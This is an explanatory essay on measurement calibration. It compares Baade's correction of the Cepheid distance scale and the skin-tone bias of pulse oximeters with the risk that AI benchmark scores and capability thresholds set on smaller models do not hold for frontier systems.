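# Baade's Cepheid error and the transfer of AI evaluation calibrations from small models to frontier systems

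## What it means to calibrate a scale on one group and use it on another

Calibrating a scale establishes how its readings correspond to the quantity people want to know. This requires cases where they already know that quantity by other means, and those tend to be the easy cases, such as nearby stars or healthy volunteers. They then use the scale on harder cases. If the two groups differ in a way that affects the reading, the scale can be wrong for the second group even if it passes every check on the first. Astronomers made this kind of error, and in 1952 Walter Baade showed that their scale of cosmic distances was too short by a factor of two. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of problem, because scales based on smaller or older AI models may not hold for the most capable ones.

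The pulse oximeter, the clip that a nurse puts on a patient's fingertip, is a plain example of the problem. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how the transmission of each changes as the blood pulses. The comparison yields a ratio, R, and the device converts R into an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the conversion as a straight line:

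estimated saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R

Oximeter manufacturers find the constants C₁ and C₂ by recording R in a group of people, measuring the oxygen in their arterial blood directly, and fitting the line. Usually about 85% of the people in the group have light skin. An oximeter's red light covers a small band of wavelengths, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs short wavelengths more than long ones. Dark skin therefore shifts the light towards the long end of the band, which lowers R and makes the oxygen estimate too high.

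The people in the experiment are the calibration population, the group used to set the scale. The patients are the target population, the group to which doctors apply the scale. Skin pigment is the hidden property because it differs between the two groups, it affects the reading, and the equation has no term for it.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five types of oximeter that England's National Health Service had supplied to covid patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with simultaneous samples of arterial blood. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. The health service had told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and a small shift near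 that cut-off can leave many more patients with low oxygen without a warning. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across the five devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

The usual quality check did not reveal this. The international standard for oximeters measures accuracy with a single figure, the root mean square of the errors. In the English data, that figure showed no consistent pattern by skin tone because random scatter between readings hid the small systematic shift. The standard requires observations from only ten people and does not specify their skin tone.

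Calibrating on a broader population would not by itself fix the error. Benner and colleagues point out that constants calibrated on a mostly dark-skinned group would produce errors in the opposite direction for light-skinned patients. They would rather change the instrument to use light of a single wavelength, which pigment cannot shift. In January 2025, the US FDA proposed that manufacturers test their devices on more people and across the whole range of skin pigmentation. These tests can at least reveal the error, even where no single pair of constants removes it.

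Oximeters have another weakness that doesn't depend on skin color. Experimenters can lower a healthy volunteer's oxygen only so far. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* that the calibration below that level is usually an extrapolation. The sickest patients fall in this range, where the calibration hasn't been checked.

Either weakness could affect a scale of distances to galaxies or a scale of AI ability, but the comparison is an analogy and does not show that any AI scale is wrong. Developers can train a model towards a test, whereas a star does not change in response to how astronomers measure it. AI models also differ from one another in many ways at once, while Baade's stars fell into two classes. Whether the astronomical case is any guide depends on which properties separate the old models from the new, whether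 those properties affect the scores, and by how much.

### Magnitude and the distance modulus

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a lower magnitude means a brighter object. The Greek astronomer Hipparchus put the brightest stars in the first magnitude and the faintest visible ones in the sixth. In 1856, Norman Pogson proposed that a difference of five magnitudes should mean a factor of exactly 100 in brightness, according to the teaching pages of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One magnitude is then a factor of the fifth root of 100, or about 2.512.

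Apparent magnitude, written m, measures how bright an object looks from Earth. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, has m = −1.44, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye have m of about 6.5. The Hubble Space Telescope has observed a pulsating star in the galaxy M100 at magnitude 26, about 60 million times fainter than the faintest stars the naked eye can see.

A star can look faint because it gives out little light or because it is far away, and apparent magnitude does not separate the two. Astronomers therefore also use absolute magnitude, M, the magnitude that the star would have at a standard distance of 10 parsecs. (A parsec is about 3.26 light years.) The gap between m and M depends only on distance, provided that nothing dims the light on the way, and Swinburne University of Technology's *Distance Modulus* derives the relation in a few steps. Light spreads out, so the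 brightness of a star falls with the square of its distance d. At 10 parsecs the star would be (d/10)² times as bright as it looks from where it is. By Pogson's rule the same ratio equals 100 raised to the power (m − M)/5. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

The difference m − M is the distance modulus. Betelgeuse has m = 0.45, and CSIRO's worked example gives it M = −5.14, so the modulus is 5.59. The distance is 10 × 10^(5.59/5), or about 131 parsecs.

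Astronomers can calculate a star's distance from how bright it looks if they know its absolute magnitude, M, which measures its true brightness. For nearby stars, they can measure the distance by geometry, from the star's small apparent shift as the Earth orbits the Sun, and work back to M. Most stars are too far away for that, so astronomers need a type of star whose true brightness they can infer from something else they can observe. Cepheids meet this need because they swell and shrink regularly, with a period that indicates their absolute magnitude. Astronomers still have to set the zero point of this relation, the constant that anchors it, using Cepheids whose distances have been found independently. Those Cepheids are the calibration population, and Cepheids in other galaxies are the target population. When Edwin Hubble used Cepheids in other galaxies in the 1920s, he made what the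 American Institute of Physics' *Why Hubble's Distances Were Too Small* calls the "not unreasonable assumption" that they resembled the Cepheids nearer home.

If the zero point is wrong by δ magnitudes, every M is wrong by δ and every distance is wrong by the same factor, 10^(δ/5). An error of one magnitude changes the distances by a factor of about 1.6, and an error of 1.5 magnitudes changes them by a factor of about 2. Comparing one galaxy's distance with another's will not reveal the error, because the ratio between them stays the same.

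### Benchmarks, training and the frontier

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main stages in which developers set these numbers. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematical problem.

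The usual measure of a training run's scale is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run of known size, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Evaluators run a model on benchmarks to find out what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, so that results for different models are comparable. Its score is related to ability roughly as R is related to blood oxygen. The score is easy to obtain, but people mostly want it as a guide to something else, such as whether the model could do an engineer's job or help a novice make a weapon.

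A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A small model here means one trained with far less computation than the frontier model it is used to predict. An earlier model is one from a previous generation, whatever its size. Every frontier model becomes an earlier model, often within months.

Developers judge frontier models by cheaper stand-ins partly because of cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes how these costs limit experiments. Suppose a developer wants to know whether more mathematical text in pretraining would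 improve a model's reasoning. The effect of the extra text is the expected result of the training recipe with it minus the expected result of the same recipe without it. Measuring that difference at full size takes at least two full-size training runs, and at the frontier a developer can afford only one.

The other reason is that a developer has to choose the recipe before the model exists, and legislators have to write a law before they can see the models it will govern. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a rule based on the best models of its day will apply three years later to models trained with about 125 times as much computation.

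### Three uses of an old calibration

Developers use small models to predict how a large one will perform. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) study two common methods in *Signal and Noise*. In the first, a laboratory choosing between two collections of text trains a small model on each and picks the collection whose model scores better on a benchmark. This works if large models trained on the same collections would rank in the same order, and the share of pairs that keep their order is the method's "decision accuracy". In the second, the laboratory trains a series of small models, fits a formula to their results (a scaling law), and calculates what the large model should score. The second method is more demanding because it has to predict the actual score, not only the ranking. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a "ladder" of small models for this purpose and made the forecast in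 two steps. They used the size of the model and its data to predict its loss on a task, which measures how far its predictions fall short of the right answers, and then used that loss to predict the score.

König and colleagues stress that no number of experiments on small models can establish that a pattern continues at larger scale. Someone has to train larger models to find out. People who speak of a "scaling law" are usually claiming that the pattern will continue. The laboratory does eventually train the large model and can then compare its score with the forecast. When the choice is between two collections of text, this check is incomplete, because nobody trains the large model on the rejected collection.

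Evaluators also place new models on an existing scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and Epoch AI includes a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. How much ability a benchmark score indicates depends on the benchmark's difficulty, which is estimated largely from models already on the scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a developer can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving its general ability. The same score then represents less ability than it did in the older models. This is harder to detect than a failed forecast because general ability has no equivalent of an arterial blood sample, so there may be no later measurement to check the score against.

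The remaining use is to apply a threshold that people chose when weaker models were the best available. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards once their models reach a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. A law can instead set its threshold in training computation, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. In both cases, people had to judge from the models of the time how much danger a given reading indicates.

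Small biases affect threshold decisions more than rankings. In the English hospitals, a shift of about one point in the reading multiplied the rate of missed cases by 2.3 to 7.1, depending on the device. A capability scale with a similarly small bias could rank models in the right order but place a dangerous one just below the threshold. A bias in the other direction would give a harmless model safeguards it does not need.

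## How the Cepheid distance scale was built and why its error lasted

Three astronomers built the Cepheid distance scale between 1912 and 1918. Henrietta Leavitt found that a Cepheid's period tracks its brightness, Ejnar Hertzsprung set the zero point, and Harlow Shapley extended the relation to a second kind of variable star. Baade (1956) reviewed their work in *The Period-Luminosity Relation of the Cepheids* and judged that Shapley had made a "fatal step" by treating two kinds of star as one. Astronomers accepted Shapley's result for 30 years, and several tested it and thought they had confirmed it.

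### From Leavitt's stars to Shapley's curve

At the Harvard College Observatory, Leavitt measured variable stars on photographs of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies close to our own. In 1912 she published the periods and magnitudes of 25 variables in the Small Cloud. Their periods ran from 1.25 to 127 days, and the stars with longer periods looked brighter. The stars in the Cloud are all nearly the same distance from Earth, so the ones that looked brighter really were brighter. Leavitt could not work out their absolute magnitudes, because nobody knew how far away the Cloud was.

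Leavitt's part of the work has held up. Breuval, Huang and Riess (2025), in *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt*, found her 25 stars in modern surveys and confirmed that all are classical Cepheids, the type that later astronomers used to measure distances to galaxies. Most of her periods agree with the modern values to about a hundredth of a day. Her relation still holds in modern measurements of the same stars, with half the scatter.

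Hertzsprung supplied the missing zero point in 1913. He estimated the distances of 13 Cepheids near the Sun from their motions and found an absolute magnitude of −2.3 ± 0.3 for a Cepheid with a period of 6.6 days. Cervantes-Cota, Galindo-Uribarri and Smoot (2023), in *The Unsettled Number*, write his relation as

M = −0.6 − 2.1 log₁₀ P

where P is the period in days. The zero point, −0.6, is the absolute magnitude of a Cepheid with a period of one day. The relation put the Small Magellanic Cloud 33,000 light years away. As Baade remembered it, the next largest distance that anyone had determined for an individual object was 130 light years. Hertzsprung's paper misprinted the new distance as 3,000 light years, which may be why it attracted little attention.

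Shapley wanted to measure the distances to globular clusters, which are dense, round groups of old stars. Leavitt's colleague Solon Bailey had found many variable stars in them with periods of about 0.2 to 1 day, then called cluster-type variables and now called RR Lyrae stars. Those in the same cluster all had nearly the same brightness, so they would make excellent distance indicators if someone could find their absolute magnitude. Shapley could not use Hertzsprung's method on them because astronomers had measured the motions of only two or three.

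He got round this by using a few globular clusters that also contain variables with periods longer than a day. Bailey had found five in Omega Centauri, along with more than a hundred cluster-type variables. Shapley assumed that these five were Cepheids like Leavitt's, so their periods gave him their absolute magnitudes and therefore the distance of the cluster. Because the cluster-type variables were at the same distance, he could also work out their absolute magnitude, about −0.3. This gave him a single curve for all periods from a few hours to many weeks, but only a handful of stars connected its two parts. Joining two scales in this way, through objects assumed to be equivalent on both, is called linking.

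The long-period variables in clusters get brighter with period, and the slope is close to that of the classical Cepheids, so the shape of the curve did not show that they were a different type of star. Smith (1998), in *Solon Bailey and the Period-Luminosity Relation*, points out that Bailey's 1902 data on Omega Centauri already showed a crude relation between period and brightness, years before Leavitt's paper. In January 1918 Shapley wrote to the astronomer Arthur Eddington that the law was "very prettily defined" by 230 stars, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Shapley, Harlow*.

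Shapley (1918), in *Studies Based on the Colors and Magnitudes in Stellar Clusters*, mentions an objection from Hertzsprung, although Baade recalled that nobody protested that year. Hertzsprung had argued in several notes that cluster-type variables must be faint. The brightest of them, RR Lyrae, drifts quickly across the sky, which suggests that it is close, and if it is close, it must be dim to look no brighter than it does. Shapley replied that the curve itself had established that the two groups were of similar luminosity, which was circular because Hertzsprung was disputing that part of the curve. Shapley also had a better reply, which was that spectra showed RR Lyrae and four similar stars moving towards or away from Earth much faster than ordinary Cepheids, so RR Lyrae's quick drift could come from real speed and not from nearness.

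In Shapley's data, the two groups differed clearly in position and period. The cluster-type variables lay on average 960 parsecs from the plane of the Milky Way, compared with only 150 for the longer-period Cepheids. Just four of the 139 stars he listed as typical had periods between one and three days, so the groups were almost separate in period. He thought the cluster-type variables lay farther from the plane because they moved faster and could therefore travel farther from it. He also warned that the greatest risk of serious error was the "unintentional inclusion of some stars that are not typical Cepheids", and he moved doubtful cases, including W Virginis, to a separate table.

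W Virginis later became the prototype of the stars that had misled Shapley. The long-period variables in globular clusters belong to population II, Baade's class of old stars, while Leavitt's and Hertzsprung's Cepheids belong to population I, the young stars of spiral arms. At the same period, a population I Cepheid is about 1.5 magnitudes brighter. Shapley's curve accounted for a star's period but not its population, which was the hidden property.

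### Distances from small motions

The link alone would not have made galaxy distances wrong, because astronomers measured them with classical Cepheids, the type Hertzsprung had used to set the zero point. But the zero point was also wrong. Hertzsprung and his successors had to derive it from motions so small they could barely measure them.

A star's proper motion is its yearly drift across the sky, measured in arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Part of this drift comes from the Sun's own movement, which makes other stars appear to slide backwards, and nearer stars slide more. Each star also moves on its own account, so astronomers average over a group and hope that the individual movements cancel. They find the Sun's speed relative to the group from radial velocities, the speeds at which the stars approach or recede, which they measure from shifts in the stars' spectra. *Estimates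 of the zero point of the P-L relation* treats the resulting formula as a fundamental way to fix the distance scale:

r = S sin λ / (4.74 μ)

Here r is the distance in parsecs, S is the Sun's speed in kilometres per second, μ is the drift in arcseconds a year, and λ is the angle between the star and the direction of the Sun's motion. The factor 4.74 converts the units.

*The Zero Point of the Period-Luminosity Curve* (Wilson, 1939) was the most thorough use of this method before Baade. Wilson found that the Sun moves at 28.1 kilometres per second relative to the Cepheids, and that their average drift, after allowing for the angle, was about 0.008 arcseconds a year. Dividing 28.1 by 4.74 × 0.008 gives a distance of about 740 parsecs. At that distance, the stars' average apparent magnitude of 7.96 corresponds to an absolute magnitude of −1.39.

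The drift was about as large as the typical error in measuring one star. Wilson would have liked to discard every star with a probable error above 0.010 arcseconds a year, but he had so few Cepheids that he kept those with errors up to 0.015. Averaging reduces random errors, but a small error common to many of the stars would remain. If the true average drift were 0.004 arcseconds a year instead of 0.008, the Cepheids would be twice as far away and 1.5 magnitudes brighter. The Sun moves much faster relative to the cluster-type variables, so their average drift was larger, about 0.019 arcseconds a year, and easier to measure.

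Better data did not entirely remove this weakness. Layden, in *Stellar Absolute Magnitudes via the Statistical Parallax Method*, reviewed results from the Hipparcos satellite, which measured stellar positions from space in the 1990s. Five groups applied the method to RR Lyrae stars, and their results agreed well. For Cepheids, however, the method gave a zero point considerably fainter than the one from direct geometric distances.

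Dust also contributed to the error. Cepheids lie close to the plane of the Milky Way, where dust between the stars absorbs some of their light. An astronomer who ignores the dust will think the stars are intrinsically fainter than they are and set the zero point too faint. Hertzsprung ignored it. Shapley had allowed for it in a 1914 paper with Henry Norris Russell, using a figure of about two magnitudes per thousand parsecs. He changed his mind the next year, after he found no sign of dust in the direction of the Hercules cluster, which was an easy case for calibration because it is well away from the dusty plane. Cervantes-Cota and colleagues note that he was right about that cluster but wrong to extend the finding to the rest of the sky.

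Dust is unlikely to explain the whole error in the zero point. The same review puts the dimming of the Cepheids at about 1.5 magnitudes, which would be enough, but Wilson corrected for dust, by 0.63 magnitudes at the average distance of his stars, and still found the old zero point nearly right. Baade blamed both dust and the tiny motions, which fits Wilson's result better.

### The confirmations of 1933 and 1939

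By the 1930s astronomers had measured the motions of enough stars to test both ends of Shapley's curve. In 1933 Priscilla Bok and Constance Boyd published the first of the two tests that Baade singled out. From the proper motions of 58 cluster-type variables, they found an average absolute photographic magnitude of +0.08 ± 0.15, compared with 0.0 from Shapley's curve.

Wilson's paper followed in 1939 and covered both groups. It used radial velocities for 157 Cepheids and 67 cluster-type variables, but only 86 of the Cepheids and 55 of the cluster-type variables had usable proper motions. Baade mistakenly described the paper as resting on the proper motions of 157 Cepheids. Wilson used two methods to estimate how far each group lay from Shapley's curve. The first was the method of motions, and the second used the rotation of the Milky Way, which produces a pattern in the radial velocities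 that grows with distance. He gave the second method half the weight of the first.

| Wilson's correction to Shapley's curve, in magnitudes | Cluster-type variables | Cepheids |
|---|---|---|
| From motions | +0.18 | −0.38 |
| From galactic rotation | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| Weighted average | 0.00 | −0.14 |

Wilson put the probable error of each average at about 0.2 and concluded that the zero point was "essentially correct". He also took the near-equality of the two averages as some confirmation that a single curve fitted both groups. Baade wrote that such results "greatly strengthened the faith" in the relation. On Baade's later figures, the Cepheids needed a correction of about −1.5, which differs from Wilson's answer by nearly seven times Wilson's probable error.

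The test on cluster-type variables succeeded because two mistakes had cancelled. Call the true magnitudes of population I and population II Cepheids at some period M₁ and M₂. Since the first kind is 1.5 magnitudes brighter,

M₁ = M₂ − 1.5

The motions of nearby population I Cepheids had given a value about 1.5 magnitudes too faint, M₁ + 1.5, which equals M₂. Shapley assigned this value to the population II variables in Omega Centauri, for which it was about right, so his absolute magnitude for the cluster-type variables was also about right. Bok and Boyd had tested the cluster-type end of the curve. Their result would have supported the other end only if the two kinds of Cepheid were equally bright, as Shapley assumed.

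Wilson's result for the cluster-type variables added less than it seems to, because his sample was largely the same as that of Willem Luyten, Bok and Boyd, and he took nearly all of the stars' proper motions from their Harvard measurements.

That left his Cepheids as the only direct test of the faulty end, and the test was weak. His two methods differed by 0.75 magnitudes, and their average was near zero because one correction was negative and the other positive. The result also depended heavily on the allowance for dust. Without it, the motions would have made the Cepheids about a quarter of a magnitude fainter than the curve, instead of 0.38 brighter. Wilson took that allowance, and the constant of galactic rotation that his second method needed, from his colleague Alfred Joy. Joy's paper, *Rotation Effects, Interstellar Absorption, and Certain Dynamical Constants of the Galaxy*, used distances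 he had derived from the period-luminosity curve. The rotation method was therefore circular, since an error in the curve would also have changed Joy's constant, and Wilson would not have detected it.

Earlier studies had shown signs of a problem with the zero point. Wilson noted that their proposed corrections spanned about 1.5 magnitudes, as much as the error Baade eventually found, but he trusted his larger sample of stars. His 86 Cepheids included W Virginis, which Shapley had set aside in 1918. One star could hardly change the average, but its inclusion suggests that sorting Cepheids into kinds was not then a priority.

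### Andromeda's faint clusters

In 1931 Hubble had already found that the brightest globular clusters in the Andromeda galaxy were about 1.5 magnitudes fainter than the brightest in the Milky Way. He had provisionally identified 140 objects in Andromeda as clusters, according to Barton (2023) in *Hubble’s Constellation I in M31?*. The discrepancy worried few people at first, because the total brightness of the Milky Way's own clusters was uncertain. Then W. H. Christie measured it with better equipment, and the discrepancy remained.

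Baade and Hubble argued about the difference in cluster brightness on cloudy winter nights at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California. Baade thought a real difference would be hard to explain, because the two galaxies had about the same number of globular clusters and the brightest clusters in each ought to be alike, so he suspected an error in one of the distances. Hubble warned against assuming too readily that nature is uniform. He had seen that the brightest clusters in another nearby galaxy, Messier 33, were fainter still, so perhaps galaxies differed in this way. Both positions were reasonable given the evidence, and the discussions stopped because neither man could explain the difference convincingly.

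The gap of 1.5 magnitudes between Andromeda's clusters and the Milky Way's did not by itself show that the zero point was wrong by that amount. Some reviewers later said that it should have told astronomers this at once, which Baade called glib. Astronomers had measured Andromeda's distance with classical Cepheids and the distances of the Milky Way's clusters with cluster-type variables. If they had kept Shapley's single curve and made every star on it brighter by some amount δ, both galaxies' clusters would have come out farther away and brighter by δ, and the gap would have stayed at 1.5 magnitudes. Only a shift of the Cepheids relative to the cluster-type variables could close it, and this meant giving up the single curve. Baade began to doubt the curve seriously only after he had recognised the two stellar populations.

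Hubble still trusted the scale four years after he found the faint clusters. In lectures at Yale in 1935, he said of Shapley's calibration that "further revision is expected to be of minor importance".

The age of the Earth was another sign that the distance scale was wrong. Hubble had found that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distances, and the ratio of speed to distance, now called the Hubble constant, gives a rough age for the universe. Distances that are too short make the ratio too large and the age too small. Hubble's figure of about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs) implied an age of about two billion years, while radioactive dating, which did not rely on astronomy, put the Earth at about three billion. But the age of the universe also depended on the theory of its expansion, so astronomers could attribute the conflict to the theory rather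 than to the distances. Trimble (1996), in *H0*, lists the need for a longer cosmic timescale among the motives for the steady-state theory of 1948, in which the universe has no beginning.

A direct test required both kinds of star in one galaxy, where they would be at the same distance. The 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson, then the largest in the world, could just pick out Andromeda's brightest population II stars on the best nights. It could not reach the cluster-type variables, which are 1.5 magnitudes fainter. The Magellanic Clouds are much closer, but observers have to study them from the south. In 1949 Baade urged Andrew David Thackeray, at the Radcliffe Observatory in South Africa, to look for cluster-type variables in the Clouds. He thought it odd that Shapley had long spoken of globular clusters in the Large Cloud but had never found these variables in them. He also accused Shapley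 of having "monopolized the Clouds all too long", but this was a rival's complaint and does not establish that Shapley kept anyone from looking. Baade and Thackeray each made the test between 1950 and 1952.

### Mineur's average

The French astronomer Henri Mineur came close to finding the error in 1945. He used the same observations as Wilson but calculated separate corrections for the Cepheids and the cluster-type variables, and the two corrections differed. Like other astronomers, he believed that a single period-luminosity relation covered both types of star, so he treated the corrections as two estimates of one number and adopted their mean, −0.73 magnitudes.

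A correction of −0.73 lengthens every distance by a factor of 1.4. This was too small for classical Cepheids and too large for cluster-type variables, which needed no correction on Baade's figures. It still lowered the Hubble constant from the 526 that Hubble and Milton Humason obtained in 1931 to 320, in Trimble's list of published values.

Mineur's result for the Cepheids differed from Wilson's mainly because he corrected for dust more carefully. The Cepheids lie so close to the plane of the Milky Way that the estimated absorption depends on exactly where one draws the plane, so Mineur recalculated its position from the Cepheids themselves. He then checked his absorption figures by requiring that the stars' spread above and below the plane not change with their distance from the Sun.

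After Baade announced his findings in Rome in September 1952, Mineur wrote to him that they were not new. Mineur now gave the absolute magnitude of the cluster-type variables as −0.32 and that of a classical Cepheid with a one-day period as −1.54. Baade was puzzled until he reread the 1945 paper and saw that Mineur had averaged away the difference between the two groups. He also doubted the figure of −1.54, because Mineur's calculation had the Sun moving at 30.2 kilometres per second relative to the Cepheids. Baade thought 20 much more probable, which would change the magnitude to −0.92. Wilson's speed of 28.1 was open to the same doubt. Even with Baade's change, Mineur's observations would have left the two groups 0.6 magnitudes apart.

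## How Baade found the error and what it was

Baade showed that Cepheids follow two period-luminosity relations, one for each of his stellar populations, and that astronomers had set the zero point of the population I relation about 1.5 magnitudes too faint. Galaxies whose distances came from population I Cepheids were therefore twice as far away as astronomers had thought. A popular summary attributes the error to a difference in metal content between nearby and distant Cepheids, but that explanation fits neither Baade's account nor the size of the error.

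### Two populations

Baade described the two populations of stars in 1944, after observing during the war with the 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson. Many of his colleagues had left for military research, which he could not join as a German citizen, so he had less competition for the telescope. The blackout of Los Angeles also darkened the sky, according to the American Institute of Physics. He found young, hot, blue stars in the spiral arms of galaxies (population I) and older, cooler, redder ones in their centres and in globular clusters (population II).

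When stars are plotted by colour and magnitude, the two populations form different patterns. Baade concluded that their stars were in different physical states, so he saw no reason to expect a population I Cepheid and a population II Cepheid of the same period to be equally luminous. Other evidence also suggested that the two kinds of Cepheid differed. Many population II Cepheids with periods of 12 to 30 days were of the W Virginis type, and their spectra contained bright emission lines.

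If the two kinds of Cepheid differed by 1.5 magnitudes, Andromeda's globular clusters would no longer look too faint. But Baade still had only an argument that the single relation might be false.

### The Andromeda test

The Andromeda galaxy contains both populations. Baade began photographing three fields there in early autumn 1950 with the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain, which collected four times as much light as the 100-inch.

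Under the accepted relation, classical Cepheids gave Andromeda a distance modulus of 22.4, and cluster-type variables were thought to have an absolute photographic magnitude of 0.0. The cluster-type variables in Andromeda should therefore have had an apparent magnitude of 0.0 + 22.4 = 22.4, about the faintest the telescope could record in half an hour. The brightest population II stars are 1.5 magnitudes brighter than these variables, so they should have stood out at 20.9.

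| Stars in Andromeda | Absolute magnitude | Expected apparent magnitude | Baade's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest population II stars | −1.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Cluster-type variables | 0.0 | 22.4 | 23.9 (inferred) |

The first plates contradicted the prediction. At the limit of the exposure, Baade found the brightest population II stars at the magnitude predicted for the variables. The variables had to be 1.5 magnitudes fainter, near 23.9, which was too faint for him to see.

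His argument therefore depended on having identified the brighter stars correctly. Globular clusters gave him a good check. Whenever an exposure was long enough to show these stars, the outer parts of any globular cluster in the same field also began to separate into individual stars. The stars in the field were evidently as bright as the brightest cluster stars, for which he assumed an absolute magnitude of −1.5. He still had to assume that the brightest cluster stars in Andromeda matched those in the Milky Way, and Hubble had warned him against relying too much on such uniformity. His magnitudes were also provisional, because his colleague William Baum had not yet finished measuring accurate standards for such faint stars.

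With a modulus of 23.9 instead of 22.4, the distance grows by a factor of

10^((23.9 − 22.4)/5) = 10^0.3 ≈ 2

The old modulus put Andromeda about 300,000 parsecs away, or roughly a million light years. The new one put it at about 600,000 parsecs. Modern measurements give about 770,000.

### Which of the two scales was wrong

The plates showed that the accepted brightnesses of the two kinds of variable were inconsistent by 1.5 magnitudes, which left two possibilities. If the classical Cepheids were brighter than astronomers had thought, Andromeda was twice as far away. If the cluster-type variables were fainter, Andromeda's accepted distance could be correct, but the Milky Way's globular clusters were only half as far away as astronomers had thought.

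Baade attributed the error to the magnitudes of the classical Cepheids, which were less certain than those of the cluster-type variables because classical Cepheids have tiny proper motions and dusty surroundings. He also had new evidence from Allan Sandage, who had plotted the stars of the globular cluster Messier 3 down to faint magnitudes. Matching part of that plot to nearby stars gave the cluster-type variables an absolute magnitude of +0.11 ± 0.2, close to the accepted value. (Astronomers later found that differences in chemical composition complicate this kind of match.) Baade therefore kept the value of 0.0 for the cluster-type variables and discarded all earlier measurements of the classical Cepheids' absolute magnitudes.

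Baade presented the result at a meeting of the International Astronomical Union in Rome in September 1952. Immediately afterwards, Thackeray reported that he and Adriaan Wesselink had just discovered cluster-type variables in NGC 121, a globular cluster in the Small Magellanic Cloud. The old relation predicted a magnitude of 17.3, but they had found the variables close to 19. Their test was more direct than Baade's because they had observed the variables themselves.

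In 1953 Thackeray and Wesselink added two clusters in the Large Cloud. The three clusters together gave a shift of 1.4 magnitudes. They thought this was too small, because nobody had accurate standards for faint stars in the southern sky. Better magnitudes for Andromeda again gave about 1.5. Shapley and Virginia McKibben Nail got 1.6 ± 0.1 from the brightest stars in ten clusters of the Clouds.

Shapley's revision also explained why the Harvard searches for cluster-type variables in the Clouds had failed, which Baade had found very odd in 1949. The variables were fainter than the searchers expected. A later reviewer accused Shapley of trying to take credit for the discovery. Van den Bergh (2003), in *Baade, Shapley, and the Doubling of the Universe*, replied that Shapley's paper cited Baade's earlier work three times, and suspected that an over-enthusiastic newspaper article had caused the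 quarrel.

All these comparisons measured the gap between the two groups, but Adriaan Blaauw and H. R. Morgan tested the classical Cepheids on their own. They used the same method, based on the stars' motions, that had given Wilson the wrong answer. Their sample was only 18 bright Cepheids near the Sun, whose proper motions had an average probable error of 0.002 arcseconds a year. They found a zero-point correction of −1.4 ± 0.3 magnitudes, whereas Wilson's much larger but less accurately measured sample had given only −0.14.

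### The Hubble constant and the age of the universe

Doubling the distances to galaxies halves the Hubble constant, because the galaxies' speeds stay the same. Hubble's figure of about 500 became about 250, and the age it implied for the universe rose from about two billion years to four billion, which was more than the Earth's age, then estimated at three billion.

Before Baade, the estimated age of the universe was no more than 1.5 billion years, according to the American Institute of Physics. Doubling that gave at most 3 billion years, which only matched geologists' estimate of the Earth's age at the time. The present estimate for the universe is about 14 billion years.

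Hubble's distances contained errors besides the Cepheid zero point. For example, his brightness measurements for the faintest stars were wrong by as much as two magnitudes. *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (Li, Di Valentino and colleagues, 2026) cites local measurements that give a Hubble constant of 73.50 ± 0.81, about a seventh of Hubble's value. *Revising the Milky Way Cepheid Calibration* (Madore and Freedman, 2026) describes Baade's revision as the first of several disputes over a factor of two. For decades afterwards, rival groups argued for constants of 50 and 100, until measurements with the Hubble Space Telescope gave 72 with an uncertainty of 10%.

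### Nearby and distant Cepheids were the same type

Standard histories describe the error differently. According to the American Institute of Physics, Shapley calibrated the scale on one type of Cepheid in our galaxy, and Hubble applied it to another type in distant galaxies. Hubble's stars, it says, were "systematically brighter than the nearer comparison stars". Freedman and Madore (2023), in *The Cepheid Extragalactic Distance Scale*, credit Baade with establishing two populations of Cepheids and recalibrating the scale by 1.5 magnitudes, but they don't explain which stars had the wrong zero point.

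The first version is right about the Cepheids in globular clusters, which Shapley used to link the two parts of his curve. But the zero point came from Hertzsprung's Cepheids near the Sun. Shapley recalculated it from the same measurements, leaving out two stars that behaved oddly, and got nearly the same answer. Baade counted the classical Cepheids near the Sun as population I, and Hubble's Cepheids in Andromeda were also population I, so Hubble was right to assume that the two groups were similar.

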